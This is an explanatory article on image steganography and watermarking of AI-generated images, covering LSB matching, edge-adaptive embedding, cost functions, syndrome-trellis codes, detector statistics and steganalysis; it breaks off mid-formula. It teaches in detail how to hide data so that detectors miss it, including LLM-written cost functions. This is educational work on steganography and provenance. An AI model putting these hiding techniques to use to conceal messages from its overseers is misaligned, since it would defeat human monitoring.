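# Edge-adaptive embedding and the survival of watermarks in AI-generated images

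## What is the difference between a secret message and a provenance mark in an image?

Data hiding makes small changes to a digital file, such as a photograph, so that the file carries extra information without looking any different. People use it for two different purposes. In steganography, a sender hides a private message in an ordinary picture, hoping nobody will suspect it is there. In watermarking, the owner or maker of a picture puts a lasting mark into it, usually a statement about the picture itself, such as who owns it or whether an AI model generated it. Watermarking AI-generated images is a recent use, but Google DeepMind's system, SynthID, had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) described it in *SynthID-Image*.

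Secret messages and provenance marks are both often embedded by changing the busy parts of an image. Methods that do this are called edge-adaptive embedding.

### Edges, texture and smooth regions

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Here are three small patches that might come from one photograph of a house.

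```
Sky (smooth region)     Roofline (edge)         Gravel (texture)
181 181 182 182 182      42  43  42 198 199      96 143 110 171  88
181 182 182 182 183      41  42  43 197 198     152  79 134 101 160
182 182 182 183 183      43  42  41 198 198     107 165  92 148 119
182 182 183 183 183      42  41  42 199 197     138  84 157 113 170
```

A smooth region has almost no local variation. An edge is a line where brightness changes sharply, here between the third and fourth columns. A textured area has fine, irregular variation.

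Suppose the middle pixel in the second row of each patch is raised by 3. In the sky, it goes from 182 to 185. A program that predicts each pixel by averaging its four neighbours would predict 182, so its error rises from 0 to 3. In the gravel, the pixel goes from 134 to 137, but the program would predict 95.5, so its error rises from 38.5 to 41.5, which nobody would notice. At the roofline, the program would predict 80.5 for a pixel whose true value is 43, so a change of 3 would go unnoticed there too. Better methods of prediction than averaging exist, but a change is still easiest to spot where the picture is most predictable.

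The simplest way to hide data is to overwrite the last binary digit of each brightness value, called the least significant bit (LSB). To hide a 1 in the value 182, which is 10110110 in binary, the program changes it to 10110111, which is 183. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can hold 786,432 hidden bits, about 98 kilobytes. "Payload" means either the hidden bits or their number, and the "cover image" is the image before any data is hidden in it.

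An LSB payload is large and invisible to the eye, but very easy to destroy. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) describes a censor who suspects that people are passing messages in the low-order bits of uncompressed images. The censor can wipe out all the messages, without finding any of them, by randomising the low-order bits of every image, and the pictures look the same as before.

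### What counts as failure

Steganography fails when someone detects that a message exists, even if they can't read it. If a prison censor can tell that one holiday photo in a thousand carries a hidden message, the sender is in trouble, however good the encryption. Detecting such messages, through statistical traces or with trained classifiers, is called steganalysis. What the cover image shows hardly matters to the sender, who can pick whichever photo hides the message best.

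A watermark is a hidden signal meant to stay readable after the image has changed, and its existence may be public. It fails when its reader can no longer recover it. A provenance mark is a watermark that records where an image came from, including whether a generative model made it. The mark has to go into the image it describes, even if that is a plain logo, so nobody can choose a more convenient cover image.

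Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, where watermarking prioritizes robustness and steganography prioritizes undetectability. The field uses these terms more loosely. Their own system embeds identifiers that should survive a social platform's processing, which makes it watermarking by their definition, yet they call it "steganographic attribution".

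The different aims lead to payloads of very different sizes. LSB embedding fits 786,432 bits into a 512 by 512 colour image. SynthID-O, the SynthID variant that Google offers to partners, puts 136 bits into an image of that size. It gives up capacity so that those bits are hard to lose when the image is altered.

### Visibility, payload and robustness

In the doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) sets out three conflicting aims. The mark should be invisible, carry enough bits, and withstand changes such as compression and cropping. Any two are fairly easy to achieve if the third does not matter. For example, a large caption across the middle of a picture is robust and can hold plenty of information, but everyone can see it.

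One of the simpler schemes that Guan and colleagues tested shows why the aims conflict. It divides the pixels of an image into 32 segments, one for each payload bit. To each segment it adds a faint pseudo-random pattern of pluses and minuses, each of size $\alpha$, with the signs depending on the bit. The decoder, which knows the pattern, multiplies each pixel by the pattern's sign and adds everything up. With $N$ pixels per bit, the mark contributes $\alpha N$ to the total, because all its pieces now point the same way. The picture's own variation, with standard deviation $\sigma$, mostly cancels out and contributes only about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. How reliably the decoder reads a bit therefore depends on the ratio

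$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

In a 512 by 512 greyscale image with $\alpha = 1$ and a plausible $\sigma$ of 30, embedding 32 bits leaves 8,192 pixels per bit. The ratio is then about 3, and the decoder gets roughly 99.9% of bits right. Embedding 1,024 bits leaves 256 pixels per bit, so the ratio falls to about 0.53 and accuracy to about 70%, before anyone has compressed or edited the picture. Getting back to a ratio of 3 would take an $\alpha$ of about 5.7, a much stronger pattern that may well be visible in smooth areas such as sky. This formula does not exactly describe modern watermarks, which use trained neural networks. But many of them still multiply the network's changes by a strength factor, and raising it also improves accuracy and makes the pattern more visible.

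The usual measure of how far the marked image has moved from the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It takes the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values (the mean squared error, MSE) and puts it on a decibel scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

A higher figure means a closer match. The pattern gives about 48 dB with $\alpha = 1$ and about 33 dB with $\alpha = 5.7$.

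PSNR doesn't account for where the changes are, so a disturbance in the gravel gets the same score as an equally large one in the sky. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which trained an image generator to mark its own output, reported a PSNR of only about 30 dB, but the difference was very hard to see. The generator had learned to add the mark over textured areas and leave uniform backgrounds alone. Gowal and colleagues used PSNR mainly to compare versions of SynthID, and relied on human raters to judge whether the mark was invisible.

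### Undetectability

People can't see a pattern of plus and minus 1, but a classifier trained on enough marked images might detect it easily. Detection would defeat the purpose of steganography, so undetectability is its fourth aim. Provenance marks usually don't need to be undetectable. Gowal and colleagues say of their own system that, unlike steganographers, they may not care whether the public knows that content carries a watermark, and companies have openly announced plans to mark what their models generate.

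Undetectability can still be useful in a watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts it as part of a watermark's security, because an attacker who cannot tell marked images from unmarked ones will find it harder to target an attack. (The survey calls this property "imperceptibility", a word that Fernandez keeps for what people can see or hear.) One method it covers, PRC, is designed to be undetectable. PRC works inside diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step. It uses a secret key to set the signs of the starting noise, and without the key no practical test can tell the result from ordinary noise. But the survey also finds that even the latest key-based methods of this kind have limited robustness. Undetectability seems worth having if it doesn't reduce robustness, but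 so far it appears to.

### How a detector decides

Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the decoder reads correctly. Pure guessing gives 50%, so a bit accuracy of 60% is only slightly better than chance. Even a decoder that reads each bit of a 136-bit payload correctly 99% of the time recovers the whole payload in only about a quarter of images, if errors are independent. Designers therefore often use some bits for error correction. In one common setting, Adobe's open-source watermark TrustMark uses 61 of its 100 bits for the message, 35 for error correction and 4 for the version.

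Often a detector only has to decide whether an image carries the mark. Its true positive rate is the share of marked images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so one rate means little without the other. In *The Stable Signature*, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector flagged 99% of unedited marked images. It flagged 65% after the images had been cropped, colour-shifted and JPEG-compressed together.

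Suppose a company writes the same 100-bit payload into every image that its model generates. Someone finds a suspicious image, runs the decoder, and 75 of the 100 bits match. Is that good evidence? It depends on how often an unmarked image would do as well. If each bit decoded from an unmarked image is an independent fair coin flip, the chance of at least $k$ matches out of $n$ is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,2^{-n}.$$

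For 75 out of 100 this comes to about 3 in 10 million.

| Matching bits out of 100 | Chance in an unmarked image, with fair coin flips |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 54% |
| 60 or more | 2.8% |
| 70 or more | 4 in 100,000 |
| 75 or more | 3 in 10 million |
| 80 or more | 6 in 10 billion |

Fernandez points out that on a platform receiving billions of images a day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would cause millions of false alarms. The 75-bit rule would produce about 280 false alarms per billion unmarked images.

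In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) use the formula to find the smallest number of matching bits that keeps the chance of an accidental match within one in a million. For a 100-bit payload, that number is 74. For a 16-bit payload no threshold is strict enough, since even a perfect match happens by luck once in 65,536 tries. Checking an image against many payloads also makes an accidental match more likely. In *The Stable Signature*, where each user's copy of the generator had its own 48-bit payload, the one-in-a-million standard required 41 matching bits with one user and 44 with a thousand.

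### When the coins are not fair

These estimates assume that the bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like fair, independent coin flips, but real decoders break that assumption. *The Stable Signature* reports that one bit of its decoder's output was 1 about 95% of the time on unmarked images, so any payload with a 1 in that position would usually match there by chance. Correlation between bits is a bigger problem. If the 100 bits matched or missed in groups of four, they would act like only 25 coin flips, and the chance of 75 or more matches would rise from 3 in 10 million to about 7 in 1,000.

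*The Stable Signature* added a correction that removes most of the bias and correlation in the decoder's output, after which the worst bit averaged 0.68. The formula then agreed well with the false alarms observed on 1.4 million ordinary photographs. The calculation is therefore usable, but only for a decoder checked in this way.

Gowal and colleagues do not rely on the coin-flip assumption. They run the detector on a large set of $n$ held-out unmarked images and compare a new image's score with theirs. If $m$ of the $n$ images score at least as high as the new one, they estimate the chance of such a score without a watermark as $(m+1)/(n+1)$. The smallest value this method can give is $1/(n+1)$, so a claim of one in a million requires about a million unmarked images.

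False-positive rates estimated from smaller sets can easily be wrong. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds on 100 unmarked images, aiming for 1% false positives, but on 500 new images five watermarking methods had rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take 3,688 independent unmarked images without a single false alarm. Their 85 images were still enough to show that TrustMark's own detector, which accepts any valid codeword, fired on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend testing for the specific payload that should be there.

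### Why the mark has to be in the pixels

Software can also attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to an image file. The record is very hard to forge, but Kazempourradi and colleagues note that re-encoding the image, resizing it, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to a platform strips or invalidates the record, often unintentionally.

A mark in the pixels at least travels with the picture, but its designer has to choose which pixels to change. Busy areas allow a larger $\alpha$ before the mark becomes visible. But $\sigma$ is also larger there, and much of what compression discards is fine detail. Hiding in edges and texture clearly makes sense for a secret message, but it may either help or harm a mark that must last.

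## How does edge-adaptive embedding choose which pixels to change?

For a long time, most programs that hid secret messages in pixels chose the pixels without regard to what the picture showed. A random-number generator picked them, starting from a secret key that the sender and receiver shared. Luo, Huang and Huang (2010), in *Edge Adaptive Image Steganography Based on LSB Matching Revisited*, objected that this method changes pixels in smooth regions even when the message is short. In the photograph of a house, part of the message would land in the sky, while much of the gravel would go unused.

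Edge-adaptive embedding fills the sharpest edges first and moves on to smoother areas only when the message doesn't fit. To write bits into pixels, it uses a slightly older technique that improves on simple overwriting in two steps.

### From replacement to matching

Least significant bit (LSB) replacement overwrites the last binary digit of a pixel's value. It can raise an even value by one, such as 182 to 183, or lower an odd value by one, such as 183 to 182, but it never lowers an even value or raises an odd one. Couchot, Couturier and Guyeux explain in *STABYLO* that this disturbs a symmetry in the image.

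Suppose 1,000 pixels have the value 182 and 600 have the value 183. The sender fills all 1,600 with an encrypted message, which has about as many zeros as ones, so about 800 pixels end up with each value. The counts for 180 and 181, 184 and 185, and every other such pair even out in the same way. Photographs rarely have such even counts, so a program can detect the message just by counting pixel values.

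LSB matching avoids the problem. If the last binary digit is wrong, the sender adds or subtracts 1 at random, so 182 becomes either 181 or 183. Both end in 1 in binary, so the receiver can still read the last digit as before. With either method, the last digit is already right half the time, so the sender changes 0.5 pixels per hidden bit on average.

### Two bits in a pair of pixels

In LSB matching, the choice between adding and subtracting is a coin flip that carries no information. Mielikainen (2006), in *LSB matching revisited*, used that choice to carry a second bit. The sender takes pixels in pairs, $(a, b)$. The receiver reads the first bit from the last digit of $a$ and the second from

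$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{LSB}\left(\lfloor a/2 \rfloor + b\right).$$

The receiver halves $a$, drops any remainder, adds $b$, and reads 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. To embed the bits $m_1$ and $m_2$, the sender follows a four-case rule, which Battikh, El Assad and colleagues (2019) set out in *Comparative Study of Three Steganographic Methods Using a Chaotic System*.

| Last digit of $a$ | Second bit | New pair |
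|---|---|---|
| equals $m_1$ | $f(a,b) = m_2$ | $(a, b)$ |
| equals $m_1$ | $f(a,b) \neq m_2$ | $(a, b+1)$ or $(a, b-1)$, at random |
| differs from $m_1$ | $f(a-1,b) = m_2$ | $(a-1, b)$ |
| differs from $m_1$ | $f(a-1,b) \neq m_2$ | $(a+1, b)$ |

The rule works because $a-1$ and $a+1$ have the same last bit, but their halves, rounded down, differ by exactly 1. One of the two values must therefore give the right second bit.

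The pair (43, 197) from the roofline in the first section reads as 1, 0 before any change. The first bit is 1 because the last binary digit of 43 is 1. The second is 0 because half of 43, rounded down, is 21, and 21 + 197 = 218, which is even. Here is what the sender does for each possible message.

| Message | New pair | Check on the second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (43, 197) | 21 + 197 = 218, even |
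| 1, 1 | (43, 196) or (43, 198) | 21 + 196 = 217, odd; 21 + 198 = 219, odd |
| 0, 0 | (42, 197) | 21 + 197 = 218, even |
| 0, 1 | (44, 197) | 22 + 197 = 219, odd |

The sender never changes more than one pixel of the pair, and for one message in four changes neither. That makes 0.75 changes for two bits, or 0.375 per bit instead of 0.5. (Pixels at 0 or 255 need special treatment, since they can move in only one direction.)

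### The sharpest edges first

Luo and colleagues kept this rule and added a way of selecting the pairs.

1. The sender divides the image into square blocks, with sides of 1, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and uses the secret key to rotate each block by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. The sender reads the rotated image row by row as one long line of pixels and cuts the line into pairs.
3. The sender finds the highest threshold $T$, up to 31, that leaves enough pairs for the message, counting only pairs whose two values differ by at least $T$.
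4. The sender embeds two bits in each selected pair, then rotates the blocks back.

The rotation makes it harder for anyone without the key to work out which pixels form a pair. It also makes some pairs vertical neighbours in the original picture. Without these pairs, the method would miss horizontal edges such as a window sill, because side-by-side pixels along such an edge have nearly the same brightness.

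If $EU(t)$ is the set of pairs that differ by at least $t$, and the message has $|M|$ bits, the threshold is

$$T = \max\{\, t \in \{0,1,\dots,31\} : 2\,|EU(t)| \geq |M| \,\}.$$

Here is a short row of pixels, already rotated and cut into pairs, that runs from the sky across a roofline to the gravel.

```
182 182 | 181 183 | 180 175 | 42 197 | 143 96 | 110 137 | 119 105 | 98 107
```

A 4-bit message needs two pairs. The pixels differ by 31 or more in exactly two pairs, so $T$ is 31. A 12-bit message needs six pairs, so $T$ has to fall to 5.

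| Pair | Difference | 4 bits, $T = 31$ | 12 bits, $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182, 182 | 0 | | |
| 181, 183 | 2 | | |
| 180, 175 | 5 | | used |
| 42, 197 | 155 | used | used |
| 143, 96 | 47 | used | used |
| 110, 137 | 27 | | used |
| 119, 105 | 14 | | used |
| 98, 107 | 9 | | used |

Suppose the short message is 1011. The pair (42, 197) has to carry 1, 0, so the sender raises 42 to 43. The pair (143, 96) already carries the remaining 1, 1. The sender has hidden four bits by changing one pixel beside the roofline by 1. The 12-bit message also uses three pairs with smaller differences in the gravel and one pair from the sky. A 16-bit message would need every pair, so the method would no longer be adaptive.

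The threshold depends on the picture as well as the message. Mungmode, Sedamkar and Kulkarni (2016), in *An Enhanced Edge Adaptive Steganography Approach using Threshold Value for Region Selection*, used a variant without the cap of 31. As the message grew from about 400 to about 1,200 bits, the threshold fell from 170 to 145 in one colour photograph and from 119 to 95 in another.

### How the receiver finds the same pairs

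The receiver has the key but not the original image. After rotating the blocks with the key and dividing the image into pairs of pixels, the receiver reads two bits from each pair whose values differ by at least $T$. The value of $T$ must be sent with the image. Battikh and colleagues, whose variant replaces the rotation with a keyed random order of pairs, suggest storing it in the first or last five pixels, which can hold a number up to 31.

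This works only if the receiver selects exactly the same pairs as the sender. The sender doesn't change pairs below the threshold, so the receiver skips them too. But a pair at the threshold may drop below it when the sender changes a pixel. The receiver would then skip that pair, and every later bit would be out of place.

Battikh and colleagues work through such a case. They hide 13,120 bits in Peppers, a standard test photograph, and $T$ is 12. One pair of pixels has the values (141, 129), and the next two message bits are 1 and 0. 141 is odd, so it already encodes the 1, but 70 + 129 = 199 is also odd, so the pair does not yet encode the 0. The sender must change 129 by 1 and happens to add, which gives (141, 130) and reduces the difference from 12 to 11, below $T$.

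To repair this, the sender looks at pairs of the form

$$(141 + 4k_1,\; 130 + 2k_2),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are whole numbers, and takes the nearest one that differs by at least 12 and stays between 0 and 255. The result is (141, 128). The difference is 13, and since 70 + 128 = 198 is even, the receiver reads 1, 0 as intended. All pairs of this form carry the same two bits. Adding 4 to the first pixel leaves its last digit alone and raises its half by 2, and adding 2 to the second pixel leaves the sum odd or even as before.

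The repair can change the pixels by more than this. In the short row above, with $T = 5$, embedding the bits 1, 0 in the pair (180, 175) moves its pixels by a total of 3. Readjustment also leaves slightly too many pairs just above $T$, which a detector can look for.

The receiver can also find the right pixels in other ways. Mungmode and colleagues save the list of selected pairs as the secret key, so the receiver needs a new key for every image. Couchot and colleagues ignore the last binary digit of each pixel when they search for edges, and hide data only in that digit. The search therefore gives the same result before and after embedding, and nothing needs readjusting. In Lena, another standard test photograph, the search found 18,641 edge pixels among 262,144, and Couchot and colleagues hid 9,320 bits in them.

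### A cost for every pixel

A threshold divides pixels into usable and unusable, without ranking the usable ones. For long messages, Couchot and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to changing pixels that their edge detector found at its finest setting, 10 to those it found only at a coarser setting, and 100 to those it found only at the coarsest. The sender then looked for the set of changes that would carry the message with the lowest total penalty.

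Most later methods extend this idea to the whole image. Every pixel gets an embedding cost, a number for how detectable a change there would be. In the notation of Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, the total distortion is a sum over all $n$ pixels,

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\,[y_i \neq x_i],$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after embedding and $\rho_i$ is its cost. The bracket equals 1 if the pixel has changed and 0 if it has not.

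The sender wants the lowest total that still leaves room for the message. Using only the few cheapest pixels doesn't work, because each can hold only so much. If a pixel changes with probability $p_i$, and each change simply flips its last digit, it can carry at most

$$H(p_i) = -p_i\log_2 p_i - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)$$

bits. This is zero for a pixel that never changes and reaches one bit at $p_i = 0.5$. The task is therefore to minimise the expected cost, $\sum p_i\rho_i$, while the capacities $H(p_i)$ add up to the length of the message. The solution is

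$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}{1+e^{-\lambda\rho_i}},$$

with the same number $\lambda$ for every pixel.

Raising $p_i$ slightly increases the expected cost in proportion to $\rho_i$ and the capacity in proportion to $\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$. If one pixel gave more capacity per unit of cost than another, the sender could lower the total cost without losing capacity by shifting some changes to it. At the optimum, the ratio of added capacity to added cost is therefore the same for every pixel. Calling this ratio $\lambda$ gives $\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} = \lambda\rho_i$, which rearranges to the formula above.

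If a pixel can go either up or down by 1 at the same cost, each exponential gets a factor of 2:

$$p_i = \frac{2e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}{1+2e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}.$$

The only unknown is $\lambda$. Capacity falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, as *Pixel-Sensitive and Robust Steganography Based on Polar Codes* (2025) describes. The table uses the first formula for an image in which each cost applies to a quarter of the pixels.

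| Cost of changing the pixel | Probability of change, $\lambda = 1$ | Probability of change, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Capacity of the image | 0.36 bits per pixel | 0.56 bits per pixel |

Researchers call the map of these probabilities the selection channel. A longer message requires a lower $\lambda$, which spreads the changes into pixels where each change adds more distortion. Luo's falling threshold also spreads the changes, but more abruptly.

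### Clean edges and texture

The formula works well only if the costs are good. Luo's method in effect measures how busy a place is by the difference between two neighbouring pixels, so it rates the roofline pair (43, 197) as an excellent hiding place. But the roofline is a clean edge, and the pixels down its dark side have the values 42, 43, 41 and 42. A program that predicts each pixel by averaging those above and below it would predict 41.5 for the pixel whose value is 43, an error of 1.5. Raising that pixel by 3 would triple the error to 4.5.

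In the gravel, no direction gives a good prediction of the middle pixel. Its value is 134, while the average of the pixels above and below is 101, the average of those to the left and right is 90, and the averages along the two diagonals are 145.5 and 168. A change of 3 therefore hardly stands out in any direction.

Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, built their costs on this difference. Their method for pixels, S-UNIWARD, runs three wavelet filters over the image. Each filter is a small grid of weights that a program lays over the surroundings of a pixel, multiplying and adding up. The result, a wavelet coefficient, is close to zero where brightness is easy to predict in the filter's direction, and large where it jumps about. The three filters cover the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. The distortion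 is the sum of the relative changes in all these coefficients,

$$D(X,Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)-W^{(k)}_{uv}(Y)\right|}{\sigma+\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)\right|},$$

where $X$ is the cover image, $Y$ is the image after embedding, $k$ is the direction and $(u,v)$ is the position. The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that changing one pixel affects only one coefficient in each direction, moving it by 0.5, and that $\sigma = 1$. The coefficients below are invented but plausible.

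| Place | Coefficient across the edge | Coefficient along the edge | Diagonal coefficient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Roofline | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 + 0.5 + 0.5 ≈ 1.01 |
| Gravel (no edge: horizontal, vertical, diagonal) | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.024 + 0.019 + 0.031 ≈ 0.07 |

Although the roofline has the largest single coefficient, a change there has a distortion score about fourteen times as high as a change in the gravel, because one predictable direction is enough to make a pixel's score high. In the real method, changing one pixel affects a 16 by 16 patch of coefficients in each direction, so the score also depends on the pixel's wider surroundings.

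Because of this overlap, changes to neighbouring pixels interact, and their combined distortion is not quite the sum of their separate distortions. S-UNIWARD ignores this interaction. It calculates the distortion from changing each pixel alone and adds the results, which gives the simple sum that the probability formula needs.

The constant $\sigma$ affects where the changes go. In the first version, it was about $2\times10^{-15}$, and the selection channel broke up into alternating streaks of high and low probability that did not match the image. A very large $\sigma$ smoothed the selection channel so much that changes spread into simpler regions. Holub and colleagues tested a range of values against detectors and chose $\sigma = 1$.

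HUGO, WOW and HILL are three other common cost functions in this literature. HUGO, which is older than S-UNIWARD, sets high costs for changes that disturb common patterns of difference between neighbouring pixels and low costs for changes that disturb rare ones. WOW, S-UNIWARD's immediate predecessor, also uses three directional filters, but it computes a suitability score for each direction and adds the reciprocals of the scores, so one low score makes the whole cost high. In the formula given in *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography* (Wang, Yi and Wu, 2026), HILL runs a single high-pass filter over the image, averages the absolute values of the output over 3 by 3 pixels, takes the reciprocal, and averages again over 15 by 15 pixels.

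Holub and colleagues compared the selection channels of HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD on a small image with pillars, at 0.4 bits per pixel. HUGO was likely to change the edges of the pillars and the horizontal lines above them. S-UNIWARD changed only the textured areas, and WOW's selection channel looked much the same. So "edge-adaptive" is a slightly misleading name for the later methods, which are designed to avoid clean edges.

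### Costs in JPEG files

The same sum works for JPEG images. JPEG treats each 8 by 8 block of pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It stores the strength of each pattern, called a DCT coefficient, after rounding it to a multiple of a fixed quantisation step. J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of the method, hides data by changing these rounded coefficients. To calculate the distortion a change causes, a program decompresses the image with and without the change and compares the wavelet coefficients of the two.

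A sender who still has the uncompressed original can hide data with less distortion. Suppose a coefficient's exact strength is 3.48 steps. JPEG rounds it to 3, an error of 0.48. Rounding it to 4 instead would make the error 0.52, only 0.04 more. If the exact strength were 3.05, the same change would add 0.9 to the error. Coefficients close to the halfway point are therefore good places to hide a bit, and Holub and colleagues combined these differences in rounding error with their wavelet-based distortion measure.

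Holub and colleagues also found a problem with coefficients exactly halfway between two steps. Changing one appears to add no distortion, and in high-quality JPEGs these coefficients occur mostly in four of the 64 wave patterns. The sender's program therefore puts most of its changes into those four patterns, which is conspicuous. They banned changes to the exact halves in those patterns, but admitted that this was a makeshift solution.

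### Reading the message without knowing the costs

The probabilities describe how often each pixel should change over many possible messages. A sender with a particular message still has to decide which pixels to change. The receiver then has to read the message from the changed image without knowing the original image or its costs.

The solution is to store the message in parities, that is, in whether the last digits of a group of pixels add up to an odd or an even number. Take three pixels with last digits $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and two message bits:

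- the first bit is 1 if $x_1 + x_2$ is odd, and 0 if it is even;
- the second bit is 1 if $x_2 + x_3$ is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Suppose the last digits are 1, 0, 0, so that the pixels currently read as 1, 0, and the message is 0, 1. Both parities are wrong. The sender can correct them by flipping the middle digit, which gives 1, 1, 0, or by flipping the two outer digits, which gives 0, 0, 1. If the middle pixel is in the sky, with a cost of 10, and the outer pixels are in gravel, with costs of 1 and 2, two changes for a total of 3 are better than one change for 10. (The three pixels need not be neighbours, since the key can shuffle the image first.)

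The receiver gets 0, 0, 1 and computes 0 + 0 = 0, which is even, and 0 + 1 = 1, which is odd, so the message is 0, 1. The receiver would have used the same calculation if the sender had flipped the middle digit, and doesn't need the costs or the original pixels.

If all three pixels are equally suitable to change, one flip is always enough and one message in four needs none, so the average is again 0.375 changes per bit. Longer groups need fewer changes per bit. Couchot and colleagues describe a code that stores three bits in seven pixels and never changes more than one of them, for an average of about 0.29 changes per bit.

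For a whole image, the sender needs thousands of overlapping parities. One can write them as a matrix $H$ of zeros and ones, with a row for each message bit and a column for each pixel, and look for the cheapest set of last digits $y$ that satisfies $Hy = m$, where all sums count only odd or even. With an arbitrary matrix, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Syndrome-trellis codes make the search fast by building $H$ from a small block, repeated along the diagonal and shifted down one row each time. Here is a miniature version for four message bits and eight pixels:

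$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&1&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sender works from left to right, two pixels at a time. The first message bit depends only on $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the sender can discard the settings that give the wrong bit. Two remain, one with $y_1 = 0$ and one with $y_1 = 1$. The second bit depends on $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_4$. For each value of $y_3$, there are two ways to produce the correct bit, one from each remaining setting, and the sender keeps the one with less total distortion. No later message bit depends on $y_1$, $y_2$ or $y_4$, so the discarded way could never have led to less distortion overall.

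The sender keeps only two candidates after each step, although 16 of the 256 possible settings of the eight digits carry the message. At the end, the sender chooses whichever of the last two causes less distortion. Practical codes use taller blocks, which bring the distortion closer to the theoretical minimum but leave more candidates to track. Holub and colleagues used a height of 12, which requires tracking up to 4,096 candidates at a time. The amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

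The receiver needs the matrix and the length of the message, and recovers the message by multiplying. In Luo's threshold method, the receiver has to repeat the sender's selection of pairs, so the sender has to make sure that embedding doesn't disturb it. Parity codes remove this constraint, so the sender can use any costs, including costs computed from an uncompressed original that the receiver will never see.

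### The search for better costs

*Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) notes that syndrome-trellis codes separated coding from the design of costs, so researchers could concentrate on the costs. Holub and colleagues wrote that designing them was essentially the only task left to the steganographer. Nobody has an accurate statistical model of photographs for deriving the right costs, so designers rely on plausible rules like S-UNIWARD's and test them against detectors.

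Some newer methods train a neural network on a large set of images to produce the costs. Wu and Wang instead had a large language model write short programs that compute them. The model receives an existing cost function and an instruction to improve it, and writes several variants. A trained detector quickly scores each variant that runs. The researchers then train a new detector against each promising variant, since a variant may score well only because the first detector wasn't trained on it. The best programs go back to the model as starting points for the next round.

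Wang and colleagues added a library of 228 steganography papers for the model to consult, and started the search from HILL, WOW and S-UNIWARD. The improved version of HILL still measures texture, but in two ways. It applies HILL's usual filter and takes the difference between each pixel and the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, then multiplies the two results and takes the square root. The product is close to zero if either measure is, so a pixel has to look textured by both measures to become a good candidate for change.

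## How well do edges and texture hide the changes from detectors?

Texture hides changes from detectors, but less well than the first experiments suggested. An analyst can also use a sender's preference for texture to work out where to look for changes.

### What a detector measures

The analyst has only the suspect image, not the cover image. Searching the raw pixels for changes of 1 is hopeless, because such a change is tiny compared with the difference between a roof and the sky. A steganalysis program therefore predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error. This removes most of the picture and leaves the fine variation, where a message would be.

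In a hypothetical patch of sky, the prediction is exactly right for 80% of the pixels, 1 too high for 10% and 1 too low for 10%. In a second patch, of gravel, every error from −40 to +40 is equally common. The sender fills both patches by LSB matching, which changes half of the pixels by 1, up or down at random. The table shows how this changes the errors if the predictions stay the same.

| Prediction error | Sky before | Sky after | Gravel before | Gravel after |
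|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 45% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| +1 or −1 | 20% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| +2 or −2 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The share of perfect predictions drops by almost half in the sky. In the gravel, as many pixels move into each error value as out of it, so the counts change only at the far ends of the range.

The variance of the errors also makes the changes easier to detect in the sky than in the gravel. The changes add 0.5 to the variance in either patch, raising it from 0.2 to 0.7 in the sky and from 546.7 to 547.2 in the gravel. In a sample of 10,000 gravel pixels, chance alone shifts the variance by about 5. The analyst also doesn't know what the variance of this gravel was before the changes.

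Real detectors use many predictors at once and count which errors occur side by side. Rounding each error to one of five values and taking four neighbouring pixels at a time gives 625 combinations to count. The spatial rich model (SRM), a large collection of such counts, describes each image with 34,671 numbers. Holub and colleagues gave these numbers to an ensemble of simple classifiers. Each classifier learns from example images a weighted sum that separates those with messages from those without, and the ensemble combines the classifiers' decisions.

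They measured security by the detector's error,

$$P_E = \min \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{FA} + P_{MD}\right),$$

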